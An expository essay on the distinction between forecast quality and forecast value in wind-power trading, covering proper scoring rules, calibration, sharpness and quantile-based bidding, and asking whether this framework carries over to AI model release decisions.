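# Forecast quality and forecast value: does the wind-power framework carry over to AI release decisions?

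## The two fields and the question

Forecast quality is how well forecasts match what happens, regardless of how anyone uses them. Forecast value is what a particular decision-maker gains by using the forecast instead of some alternative, such as a long-run average or no forecast at all. Wind-power researchers adopted this distinction from meteorology because electricity traders and grid operators lose money when a forecast is wrong, and the same error can cost two users very different amounts. AI developers, and the evaluators and regulators who check their models, face a similar problem. They must use uncertain estimates of what a model can do and what harm it might cause to reach a single verdict on releasing it. It is not obvious that the wind-power framework would help them, despite the similarity.

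### Committing before the wind arrives

Electricity is hard to store, so production has to match consumption at every moment. In the Nordic countries, most of that matching happens a day early. *The power market*, Energifakta Norge's guide to the Norwegian system, describes an auction in which producers and buyers submit offers for each 15-minute interval of the next day. Bidding closes at noon Central European Time and the results follow at 12:45, according to *About the Day Ahead Auction in Nordics & Baltics*, a help page from the power exchange Nord Pool. Anyone who wants to sell wind power for noon tomorrow must therefore name an amount by noon today. The lead time is about a day and a half for tomorrow's last intervals.

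A hydropower station can usually keep such a promise by letting more water through. A wind farm's output depends on the wind, and its owner can only turn the turbines down. If the owner has sold 12 megawatts (MW) and the wind supplies 8, the missing 4 must come from elsewhere, and the owner pays for the shortfall. A producer who sees a changed weather forecast can correct part of the error by trading in a second market, which stays open until one hour before the operating hour, according to Energifakta Norge. The grid operator deals with any remaining imbalance.

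The operator has to commit early as well. *Wind Energy* (Pinson, 2013), a survey for statisticians, describes a simplified version of the problem. When the bidding closes, the operator chooses two amounts of reserve capacity for each hour of the next day, one to raise production if the system falls short and one to lower it if there is too much. Together, these have to cover errors in the demand forecast, breakdowns of power stations and lines, and errors in the wind forecast. Too little reserve risks a shortage, while too much wastes money, since reserve providers in Norway, for instance, get paid for being available whether or not the operator calls on them.

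Even a perfect day-ahead forecast of wind speed would leave a wind farm's output quite uncertain. Pinson plots six months of hourly measurements from Klim, a Danish wind farm of 35 turbines with a capacity of 21 MW. At a measured wind speed of 5 metres per second, the farm produced anything from 0 to 7 MW, and at 10 metres per second, between 6 and 15 MW. Output also depends on wind direction, air density and how much the turbines block the wind from each other. Errors in the weather forecast add to this uncertainty.

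### What a forecaster can hand over

In this example, which uses invented but plausible numbers, a forecaster predicts noon output tomorrow for a wind farm of Klim's size, which can produce between 0 and 21 MW. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that output will be below 4 MW, a 50% chance that it will be below 9 MW, and a 90% chance that it will be below 16 MW. These three values divide the range into four intervals, and the probability is spread evenly within each one.

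This is a predictive density, a forecast that gives a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. It can be written as a function *F*, where *F*(*y*) is the probability that output will be at most *y*. Here *F*(4) = 0.1, *F*(9) = 0.5 and *F*(16) = 0.9.

The inverse of the same function gives the quantiles. The *α* quantile, *F*⁻¹(*α*), is the value that the outcome stays below with probability *α*. The 0.9 quantile of this forecast is 16 MW, so the farm should exceed 16 MW one time in ten. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is 9 MW.

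A single-valued forecast, also called a point forecast, gives one number and no uncertainty. The mean of this distribution is about 9.65 MW, the median is 9 MW, and a cautious forecaster might report 4 MW. All three are defensible summaries of the same belief. A user who receives only "9" cannot tell which summary it is, or whether the forecaster thought 16 MW was likely or nearly impossible. The best single number depends on how much errors in each direction cost the user, and for a trader facing unequal penalties it is generally neither the mean nor the median. Choosing a single number therefore implies a judgement about those costs, even if the forecaster didn't intend one.

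The density is enough for a decision about noon tomorrow alone, but some decisions need more than a separate density for each hour. If the operator's power stations take hours to start up, the operator needs to know whether a calm noon tends to come with a calm afternoon, and separate densities for noon and three o'clock don't show that. For such decisions, Pinson describes forecasts that consist of many possible paths through the whole day, called trajectories.

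### From a test result to a verdict

The AI side has its own vocabulary, which lines up with the wind vocabulary only loosely.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Suppose evaluators give a new model 40 tasks that involve breaking into practice computer networks, and it completes 22. That result holds for those tasks, with the tools and number of attempts the evaluators allowed. People want to know what the model could do on other tasks if someone tried harder than the evaluators did, and the result is uncertain evidence about that.

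A risk estimate describes how likely some harm is if people have the model, and how bad that harm would be. An example is the probability that, within a year of release, somebody uses the model for a serious attack that would not otherwise have happened. The risk depends on the model's capability, but also on who gets access, what safeguards are in place and how well the targets defend themselves.

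A release decision is the choice to deploy a model, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. Estimates can be finely graded, but a developer who thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe must still either grant access, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Restrictions such as serving only vetted customers, blocking certain requests or monitoring more closely add options, but the developer either applies each one or doesn't. A delay is a refusal that the developer intends to revisit. Developers' policies and some laws are meant to settle in advance how estimates lead to decisions. They do this by naming capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they call for stronger safeguards.

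The wind trader also has to choose a single figure, but it can be anything from 0 to 21 MW, so a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different bid. Releasing a model is more like issuing a storm warning, because a small change in the risk estimate usually leaves the decision unchanged but occasionally reverses it.

### Three kinds of good forecast

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy, a pioneer in checking weather forecasts against outcomes, separated three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the correspondence between a forecast and what the forecaster actually judged. Quality is the correspondence between forecasts and the matching observations. Value is the additional benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

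A forecast can be high in quality but low in value, or the reverse. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to the subject, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The forecast will be right almost every time, but it is of little use because everyone already expects clear skies. In the opposite case, a weather model predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region, and storms do break out there, but in different spots. The forecast is poor by most standard measures, yet it may still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast for the region. Murphy summarized the point as "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

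Consistency gets less attention than the other two, but it matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. The same Joint Working Group discuss fog at airports, where missing a fog is so serious that forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often, even though this produces many false alarms. For a plain yes-or-no forecast this seems right. But a "yes" then means that fog is likely enough to matter to this airport, even if the forecaster doesn't expect it. A cyclist who would hardly mind a little fog gets the same forecast, though it was made to suit the airport's needs. If the forecaster gave a probability of 10% instead, and the airport had a rule of preparing for fog at anything above 5%, the airport would be just as cautious, the cyclist could ignore the 10%, and people could see and debate the airport's caution because it would be stated in the rule.

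A forecaster who has to give a single number faces a similar difficulty. Their belief is a whole distribution, and no one number corresponds to it until someone specifies which summary they want. The instruction "report what you believe" is therefore complete only when the forecast is a density.

### Pinson's thesis, and what he left open

Pinson holds that wind-power forecasters should produce probabilistic forecasts even when they pass on only one number. He grants that many system operators prefer single values, which they find easier to understand and to use when a decision is due. But he objects that the usual single value, the mean, is the wrong input for a large class of decisions. The right input is often a particular quantile, whose level varies from hour to hour with market conditions, differs from one problem to another, and may be unknown to the forecaster. Forecasters therefore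 need the full probability density, because they can read any quantile from it but can't reconstruct it from a single value.

Densities are harder to estimate than means. Pinson warns that methods which assume no particular shape for the distribution may become unreliable below about the 0.05 quantile and above the 0.95, because too few past observations fall there. This is often acceptable for wind traders, since the quantiles they need tend to lie nearer the middle of the distribution, but not for users concerned mainly with rare extremes.

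After showing which type of forecast suits which decision, Pinson also admits that it was "not clear" how improving the quality of those forecasts would add value for the people using them, especially if they used them badly. *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* had already explored the relation, with an application to bidding in a European electricity market. Pinson wanted more theory linking the forecaster's scores to the user's gains, along with simulations of users working with better and worse forecasts. In 2013, then, the case for using density forecasts was fairly strong, but there was much weaker support for the claim that a better-scoring density makes its user better off.

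### The argument for transfer

In wind power, it makes sense to have one party estimate probabilities and another decide what to do about them, and to judge the two jobs separately, because wind forecasting meets five conditions, though only roughly. The argument for carrying this approach over to AI is that if the release of AI models meets them too, evaluators should report distributions, and whoever is responsible for the decision should set the cut-off.

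1. Somebody observes the outcome. By tomorrow afternoon the farm's meters will have recorded what it produced at noon. The records Pinson uses from Western Denmark cover more than 400 connection points, hour by hour, for almost 22 months. Measurements contain errors too, but these do little harm so long as they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

2. The decision repeats many times. An hourly market involves 8,760 decisions a year, and the 15-minute intervals that SDAC (2025), the body that links Europe's day-ahead markets, introduced for deliveries from 1 October 2025 raise that to 35,040. With so many repetitions a trader can sensibly aim for the best average result and put up with bad days. They also make it possible to find out who forecasts well, which takes more data than one might think. Messner, Pinson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*,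 compared three forecasting models over 6,789 hours. When they looked at the first 200 hours alone, the model built to minimise absolute error lost on absolute error to one of its rivals.

3. The user knows their loss function, meaning what each combination of decision and outcome costs them. A trader knows how the market calculates penalties, though not tomorrow's prices. For other users this condition is shaky even in wind power. Messner and colleagues note that the costs are often unclear and can change over time. Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *IEA Wind Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Forecasting Solutions*, advise users to evaluate forecasts by what errors cost them, and then concede that in many cases no true cost function is available. Their fallback is a set of measures that approximates the user's own understanding of which errors hurt.

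4. The decision does not change the outcome that the forecast is about. The wind at noon is the same whatever the owner bid the day before. Turning turbines down is an exception, because it changes the output that the meters record. A very large producer might also move the market price, and Pinson assumes this away in the basic version of the trading problem while noting that fuller versions have to allow for it.

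5. Forecaster and user are separate parties. Many wind-farm owners and grid operators choose among competing forecast providers, and much of the guidance that Möhrlen and colleagues describe is about how to run such a selection. The separation matters because users have interests of their own. In a study of the Spanish electricity market, Wang, Bessa and colleagues, in *"Good" or "Bad" Wind Power Forecasts*, found that the interests of wind-farm owners may lead them to prefer biased forecasts.

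The conditions support different parts of the framework, so AI release decisions need testing against each one separately. Without observed outcomes and repetition, quality is hard to establish at all. If the loss function is unknown, quality may be measurable while value is not. A decision that changes the outcome complicates assessing both, because the forecaster then has to state which decision the forecast assumes. If the forecaster is also the user, the probabilities may still be good, but outsiders have less reason to believe them.

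## Quality: scoring a density and scoring a single number

The obvious way to score a single-number forecast of a wind farm's output is to measure its distance from the metered output. A density forecast has no such obvious score, because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is one value. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, give the example of a forecast with a 50% chance that output will lie between 1 and 1.6 MW. If the farm then produces 0.9 MW, nobody can tell from that result whether the forecaster made a mistake, because half of all such intervals should miss.

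Forecasters measure quality with a scoring rule, a formula that turns each pair of forecast and outcome into a number, and average the results over many pairs. Some formulas that look sensible are unsuitable because they give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

The forecaster in the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that noon output will be below 4 MW. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster believes and *r* the probability they report. Let *y* be 1 if output does fall below 4 MW and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference, (*r* − *y*)², and lower is better. Before noon, the forecaster expects a penalty of

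*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The forecaster's report *r* doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by honestly reporting *p*. If *p* = 0.1, reporting 0.1 gives an expected penalty of 0.09, while reporting zero gives 0.10.

Absolute error, |*r* − *y*|, looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is

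*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*r*,

which is a straight line in *r*, so the best report is always at one end. If *p* is below one half, the forecaster does best to report zero. For the 10% chance of low output, that brings the expected penalty down from 0.18 to 0.10. A forecaster paid by absolute error would never mention a 10% chance, or even a 40% chance, however much the grid operator needed to know about it.

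Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster who believes a distribution *G* can't expect a better score by reporting some other distribution *F*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. They treat scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature treats them as penalties. A rule is then proper if the expected value of *S*(*G*, *y*), with *y* drawn from *G*, is no larger than that of *S*(*F*, *y*) for any *F*. A strictly proper score thus gives forecasters a reason to be consistent in Murphy's sense, but only if they care only about their expected score.

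Gneiting and Raftery show that several intuitive rules fail this test. One rewards the forecaster with the height of the density at the value that occurred, which encourages them to exaggerate the peak of their distribution. Another adds the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome to the forecast's variance, to penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty under this rule by reporting their mean with zero variance, however uncertain they are.

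Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, 1 − *S*/*S*ref, where *S*ref is the average score of a reference forecast such as the long-run distribution of outcomes. This makes it easier to compare results across places that are harder or easier to forecast. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper. For the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

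### Scoring one wind density by hand

The forecaster's density for noon assigned a probability of 0.1 to output between 0 and 4 MW, 0.4 to output between 4 and 9, 0.4 to output between 9 and 16, and 0.1 to output between 16 and 21. Suppose the farm produces 12 MW.

The logarithmic score is

LogS = −ln *f*(*y*),

where *f*(*y*) is the height of the density at the outcome. Between 9 and 16 MW the forecaster spread a probability of 0.4 evenly over 7 MW, so the height at 12 MW is 0.4/7, or about 0.057 per MW. The score is −ln(0.4/7) ≈ 2.86.

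The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the cumulative function *F* instead:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*}]² d*x*,

where 1{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. At each threshold *x*, the forecaster has in effect given a probability that output will be at most *x*. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these yes-or-no forecasts. For thresholds below 12 MW the right answer turned out to be no, so the error is *F*(*x*), which rises from 0 to 0.67. For thresholds above 12 MW the right answer was yes, and the error 1 − *F*(*x*) falls from 0.33 to 0. Where the error runs in a straight line from *a* to *b* over a width *w*, its square contributes *w*(*a*² + *ab* + *b*²)/3. The thresholds below 12 MW contribute 1.5665 and those above contribute 0.2178, which makes the CRPS about 1.78 MW.

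The quantile score judges one quantile at a time. For a forecast *q* of the *α* quantile it is

QS = (*q* − *y*)(1{*y* ≤ *q*} − *α*).

The quantile score gives a penalty of *α* for each megawatt by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 1 − *α* for each megawatt by which it falls short. The forecaster's 0.9 quantile was 16 MW. An outcome of 12 MW is 4 MW lower, so the penalty is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. An outcome of 20 MW is 4 MW higher, so the penalty is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The CRPS is also twice the average of the quantile score over all levels *α*.

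The table compares the forecaster's density with two alternatives, for outcomes of 12 MW and 20 MW. Lower is better for every score.

| Forecast | LogS at 12 MW | CRPS at 12 MW | LogS at 20 MW | CRPS at 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's density | 2.86 | 1.78 | 3.91 | 7.59 |
| Probability spread evenly from 0 to 21 MW | 3.04 | 1.86 | 3.04 | 6.05 |
| The single value 9 MW | infinite | 3.00 | infinite | 11.00 |

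At an output of 12 MW, the forecaster narrowly outscores someone who knows only the size of the farm. At 20 MW the forecaster loses, having given only a 2% chance to anything higher. A single hour is too little evidence to show that the forecast was bad, since a good forecaster will sometimes lose to an ignorant one.

The two density scores also differ in whether they give credit for a near miss. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the exact outcome, so probability placed at 11 MW does not improve the score when the farm produces 12. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should count, while atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that take distance into account, as the CRPS does. The logarithmic score also penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely than the CRPS. Messner and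 colleagues recommend the logarithmic score where large errors are very expensive, but *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the CRPS as more robust.

There is a practical reason to prefer the CRPS for wind power. The turbines at Klim are designed to produce nothing in winds below 4 metres per second and to run at nearly constant full power between 16 and 25. As Pinson explains, probability therefore piles up at the two ends of the output range. An ordinary density can't represent a 5% chance of exactly zero, but a cumulative function, which the CRPS scores, can do so with a jump. Gneiting and Raftery describe a forecasting challenge, discussed at a 2005 workshop in Southampton, where scoring densities with the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to put artificially tall spikes on the particular values that the target could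 take.

The CRPS is also in megawatts, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error, as the bottom row of the table shows. An evaluator can therefore use it to compare a forecaster who gives densities with one who gives single numbers.

### Calibration first, then sharpness

A proper score measures calibration and sharpness together. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive densities are, which can be measured before the outcomes are known. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

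A reliability diagram checks calibration. The evaluator takes the 0.1 quantile from every forecast and calculates the share of hours in which output fell below it, which should be about 10%. They do the same for every other quantile the forecaster gave, then plot the observed shares against the stated ones. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

In one such diagram, Pinson and colleagues found that output fell below the 0.6 quantile 59.1% of the time, and no quantile was off by more than about two percentage points. They also noticed that output fell below the lower quantiles slightly too often and below the upper ones slightly too rarely, so the densities were a little too narrow. Averaging the errors over all the quantiles would have hidden this, because the positive and negative errors cancel.

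Averaging over different kinds of hours can hide large calibration errors. Pinson and colleagues tested two methods on almost two years of forecasts for Klim. Averaged over all quantiles and lead times, the deviations from perfect calibration were only 0.22 and 0.08 percentage points. But when they sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups by predicted output, the group with predictions between roughly 0.3 and 0.9 MW showed deviations of up to 16 points for one method and 10 for the other. These errors were small in megawatts, because nearly all the probability in such hours is on outputs close to zero. But a user who took the stated probabilities literally in calm weather would have been badly misled.

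Passing the calibration test is also easier than it sounds. Gneiting and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. For each one, they drew a number *μ* from a standard normal distribution to represent everything anyone could know about the current weather, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance 1. The ideal forecaster reports exactly that second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores *μ* and reports the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster knows *μ* but blends in another distribution, shifted up or down by one unit at random. The last forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, one of whom predicts too high, one too low, and one with too wide a spread.

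| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | LogS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters look calibrated, including the one who never considers the weather and the one whose every forecast contains a known flaw. They can be told apart by the widths of their forecasts and by their scores.

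Pinson and colleagues make calibration the primary requirement, even though it proves so little, and treat sharpness as the method's inherent value. One reason to put calibration first is that any forecaster can produce sharper forecasts just by narrowing their intervals, so comparing widths only makes sense between forecasters whose 90% intervals really do contain about 90% of outcomes. Users also act on the stated probabilities, so someone who plans for a one-in-ten shortage needs it to occur about one time in ten. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor sharpness. With a long enough record, a forecaster can find out that events they gave a 10% chance have been happening 15% of the time and adjust, but that adjustment won't tell them which days will be windy.

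In practice, forecasts only have to be calibrated well enough, and someone has to judge what counts as enough. *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* compares three sets of densities for a Danish wind farm. One set deviated from perfect calibration by 0.69 percentage points on average and another by 0.46, and Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis accepted both as well calibrated. The set with the larger deviation got a slightly better overall score because it was sharper. A proper score trades calibration off against sharpness by a fixed formula, whereas two analysts looking at the same reliability diagram may disagree about whether the calibration is good enough.

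The advantage of sharper forecasts is clearer in real data from Stateline, a wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington. Gneiting and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting wind speed there two hours ahead, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The simplest method took the latest measured speed and added the spread of recent errors. The second was a standard time-series method that used the site's own history. The third and most elaborate also used measurements from two nearby weather towers. The 90% intervals contained 89.2% of outcomes for the simplest method, 90.4% for the time-series method and 88.4% for the elaborate one, which was therefore furthest from its target. But the elaborate method's intervals averaged 5.31 metres per second wide, against 6.55 for the time-series method and 7.51 for the simplest, and its CRPS was the best overall, at 0.97 against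 1.12 and 1.20. It also had a better CRPS than the time-series method in each of the seven months.

### What a single number estimates

If a user wants a single number, *x*, instead of a density, the error measure determines the forecaster's best choice of *x*.

For squared error, the expected penalty is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between *x* and the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best report is the mean.

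Raising *x* by a tiny amount increases the absolute error if the outcome is below *x*, which has probability *F*(*x*), and decreases it if the outcome is above *x*, which has probability 1 − *F*(*x*). The expected absolute error therefore falls as *x* rises until the two probabilities are equal, which happens at the median.

The quantile score works the same way with unequal weights. Raising *x* increases the expected penalty at rate (1 − *α*)*F*(*x*) and reduces it at rate *α*(1 − *F*(*x*)). These rates are equal when *F*(*x*) = *α*, so the best report is the *α* quantile. This is why a trader facing unequal penalties needs a particular quantile.

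The forecaster in the example would therefore report 9.65 MW under squared error, 9 MW under absolute error and 6.5 MW under the 0.3-quantile score, all from the same beliefs about the weather. How much the choice of score matters depends on how far apart these numbers are. Under those beliefs, reporting the mean instead of the median raises the expected absolute error from 4.05 MW to 4.07 MW, while reporting the 0.3 quantile raises it to 4.55 MW.

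Tilmann Gneiting concluded in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that anyone who asks for a single-valued forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Otherwise a forecaster who guesses the wrong quantity will look less skilful than they are. According to Pinson and colleagues, most wind forecasts were means because developers had fitted their systems to squared error. Yet people in the field usually called these numbers the "most likely outcome", as Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis observe. When wind is light, the mean can be considerably higher than the most likely output, which is close to zero, because a small chance of much higher output pulls the mean up.

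These error measures are also proper scoring rules, though not strictly proper, if we treat the forecaster as holding a density and reporting a summary of it. A forecaster judged on squared error does best by reporting the mean of that density, but has no incentive to get the rest of the distribution right.

### One benchmark, three rankings

Messner and colleagues' comparison of three models tests this. They used data for one Australian wind farm from a 2014 forecasting competition, with day-ahead wind-speed forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All three models had the same input and form, a curve that converts forecast wind speed into power. The models differed only in the loss that the researchers minimised when fitting them to the first 10,000 hours, which was squared error, absolute error or the 0.3-quantile loss. The researchers then tested the models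 on the remaining 6,789 hours.

The table gives the results for the full test and for its first 200 hours. Errors are percentages of the farm's capacity, or of capacity squared for the squared error. Bold marks the best result in each column within each test.

| Test period | Model fitted to | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | 0.3-quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,789 hours | Squared error | **3.46** | 14.27 | 7.27 |
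| 6,789 hours | Absolute error | **3.46** | **13.54** | 6.61 |
| 6,789 hours | 0.3-quantile loss | 4.63 | 15.29 | **5.67** |
| First 200 hours | Squared error | **3.14** | **12.93** | 5.87 |
| First 200 hours | Absolute error | 3.68 | 13.97 | 5.87 |
| First 200 hours | 0.3-quantile loss | 4.55 | 15.97 | **5.35** |

Over the full test, each model did best on the measure the researchers fitted it to, although two tied on squared error. A buyer who ranked the models by squared error would put the quantile model last by a wide margin. If that buyer's costs followed the 0.3-quantile loss, they would reject the model that suited them best.

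The tie on squared error is unsurprising, since the mean and the median of a wind-power density are often close together. Messner and colleagues checked the tie with the Diebold-Mariano test, which is used to judge whether the average difference between two forecasters' scores is larger than chance would produce. The p-value for the two tied models was 0.98, so there was no reason to prefer either. The p-value for the quantile model against the squared-error model was about one in a hundred million.

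### How little eight days can show

The ranking is different over the first 200 hours. The squared-error model has the lowest absolute error by about one percentage point of capacity, although it trails by 0.7 points over the full test. On the quantile score it ties with the absolute-error model, which is clearly ahead of it over the full test. Only the quantile model still leads on its own measure, the quantile score, and its margin over the next-best model falls from 0.94 points to 0.52.

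Two hundred hourly forecasts cover only about eight days, and their errors are not independent. If a weather front arrives three hours late, the forecast is wrong in the same direction for all three hours. Eight days contain few fronts, so one unusual storm can decide the ranking.

The Diebold-Mariano test allows for this. If the hourly score differences were independent, the variance of their average over *N* hours would be *γ*₀/*N*, where *γ*₀ is the variance of a single difference. With correlation it is approximately

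(*γ*₀ + 2*γ*₁ + 2*γ*₂ + …)/*N*,

where *γ*ₖ is the covariance between differences *k* hours apart. As an illustration, suppose the correlation is 0.8 for neighbouring hours and shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. The variance is then nine times larger than it would be under independence, and 200 hours carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. Methods that ignore the correlation exaggerate how much the evaluator knows. Messner and colleagues give this warning about bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded hours as though they were unrelated.

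Calibration checks have the same weakness. With 200 independent hours, the share of observations below a correct 0.9 quantile would typically stray from 90% by about two percentage points, but with the equivalent of only 22, it would stray by more than six. Pinson and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't apply ordinary significance tests to reliability diagrams without first dealing with the correlation. They also object to treating a passed test as proof of calibration. The usual test assumes that the forecasts are calibrated and looks for evidence against that, which is harder to find with less data.

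A second experiment by Messner and colleagues shows how long it can take to recognise a real improvement. They added wind direction to a model that used only wind speed, which reduced the mean absolute error by about 2% on a year of past data. They then simulated a live trial with weekly results. The improved model did worse than the old one in 8 of the first 30 weeks and equalled it to three decimal places in another 5. The p-value was 0.183 after 10 weeks, 0.005 after 15, 0.027 after 30 and 0.002 after 45. They cite guidance from the International Energy Agency, which recommends that trials of competing forecasts last at least three months and ideally a year.

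## Value: what a forecast is worth to a trader or a grid operator

How much money a better forecast would earn depends on what the user decides with it and what the user's mistakes cost. A trial long enough to show which forecaster scores better doesn't measure those earnings. For a wind trader, market rules set the form of the costs of mistakes, and the best bid can be worked out from those costs and the forecast in a few lines of algebra.

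### From market rules to the best bid

Suppose the owner of the 21 MW farm sells *b* megawatt-hours (MWh) for the hour around noon tomorrow at a day-ahead price of *P* euros per MWh, and the farm then produces *Y* MWh. Running at 1 MW for one hour yields 1 MWh, so the forecaster's density for noon applies to *Y* unchanged.

If the farm produces more than *b*, the owner sells the surplus at a price below *P*. If it produces less, the owner buys the shortfall at a price above *P*. Let *π*₊ be the gap between the prices for a surplus and *π*₋ the gap for a shortfall. With a surplus, the owner's revenue is

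*Pb* + (*P* − *π*₊)(*Y* − *b*) = *PY* − *π*₊(*Y* − *b*),

and with a shortfall it is

*Pb* − (*P* + *π*₋)(*b* − *Y*) = *PY* − *π*₋(*b* − *Y*).

In both cases the first term, *PY*, is what the owner would have earned with a perfect forecast. The bid affects only the second term, the penalty. For instance, if the day-ahead price is 30 euros per MWh, the shortfall penalty is 4.03 euros per MWh, and the owner sells 12 MWh but produces 8, the revenue is 240 − 16.12 = 223.88 euros.

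This arrangement is called two-price settlement. *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts* (Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson, 2013) explains that the Nordic market penalised only imbalances that added to the system's overall imbalance. A farm with a surplus in an hour when the system was short of power got the full day-ahead price. At least one of the two penalties was therefore zero in any hour, but nobody knew in advance which one. From here on, *π*₊ and *π*₋ stand for the owner's expected penalties.

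With *F* and *f* as the forecaster's cumulative function and density, the expected penalty is

*K*(*b*) = *π*₊ ∫ (*x* − *b*) *f*(*x*) d*x* + *π*₋ ∫ (*b* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*,

where the first integral covers outputs above *b* and the second covers outputs below it. Raising the bid slightly saves *π*₊ if output turns out higher than *b*, and costs *π*₋ if it turns out lower. The slope of the expected penalty is therefore

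*K*′(*b*) = *π*₋*F*(*b*) − *π*₊(1 − *F*(*b*)).

The slope is zero where

*F*(*b*) = *π*₊ / (*π*₊ + *π*₋),

and this is a minimum, because *F* never falls as *b* rises. The best bid is thus the quantile whose level is the surplus penalty divided by the sum of the two penalties. (The expected penalty is just the expected quantile score at that level, multiplied by *π*₊ + *π*₋.) When a surplus costs more than a shortfall, the level is above one half, so the owner should sell more than the median forecast.

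Economists call this trade-off the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller faces it when ordering copies before knowing how many customers will come. Pinson credits Bremnes (2004), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression*, with the first closed-form solution for wind power. Bremnes also tested the idea in Norway. *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting* (Giebel and Denhard, 2017) reports that revenue rose from about 75–79% of what perfect forecasts would have earned to about 79–86%, depending on the forecast horizon. The baseline was the plain output of a weather model, so some of the gain may have come from better forecasts rather than better bids.

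### The same forecast at Dutch prices

*On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* gives the average penalties on the Dutch market in 2002. The table lists the quantile levels these penalties imply and the resulting best bid for noon, taken from the forecaster's density, which has a mean of 9.65 MW.

| Period in 2002 | Surplus penalty (€/MWh) | Shortfall penalty (€/MWh) | Quantile level | Best bid (MWh) |
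|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 10.93 | 4.03 | 0.73 | 13.0 |
| First quarter | 16.22 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 20.0 |
| Second quarter | 11.13 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 15.9 |
| Third quarter | 8.51 | 8.22 | 0.51 | 9.2 |
| Fourth quarter | 7.61 | 6.97 | 0.52 | 9.4 |

For the same weather forecast, the best bid ranges from 9.2 to 20.0 MWh. In the first quarter, the best bid is nearly the farm's full capacity, even though the forecast gives only a one-in-ten chance that output will exceed 16 MW. This is because a shortfall cost very little in those months. That bid relies on the forecast's 0.98 quantile, which is in the range where Pinson warned that estimates may become unreliable.

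At the year's average penalties, bidding the mean gives an expected penalty of 30.47 euros for the hour. Bidding 13.0 MWh reduces this to 25.57 euros, a saving of 16%. The expected surplus falls from 2.04 to 0.80 MWh, while the expected shortfall rises from 2.04 to 4.18 MWh. The total imbalance grows by about a fifth, but the owner pays less because most of it is now shortfall, which has a lower penalty per MWh.

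### A simulated year of trading

*Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, 2007) tested bids based on density forecasts over a year of trading on the Dutch market and found that they raised a wind farm's revenue. *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* reports a similar simulation that combined Dutch prices from 2002 with forecasts for a Danish wind farm. With one set of forecasts, a trader who bid the point forecast earned 84.88% of what perfect forecasts would have earned. Bidding quantiles instead added 5 to 6 percentage points, which cut the cost of penalties by about a third.

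The extra revenue came from combining a density forecast with knowledge of the penalties. A company that sold the trader such a forecast would have had trouble saying how much of that revenue was due to its product, because the forecast was worth that much only to someone who also understood the market.

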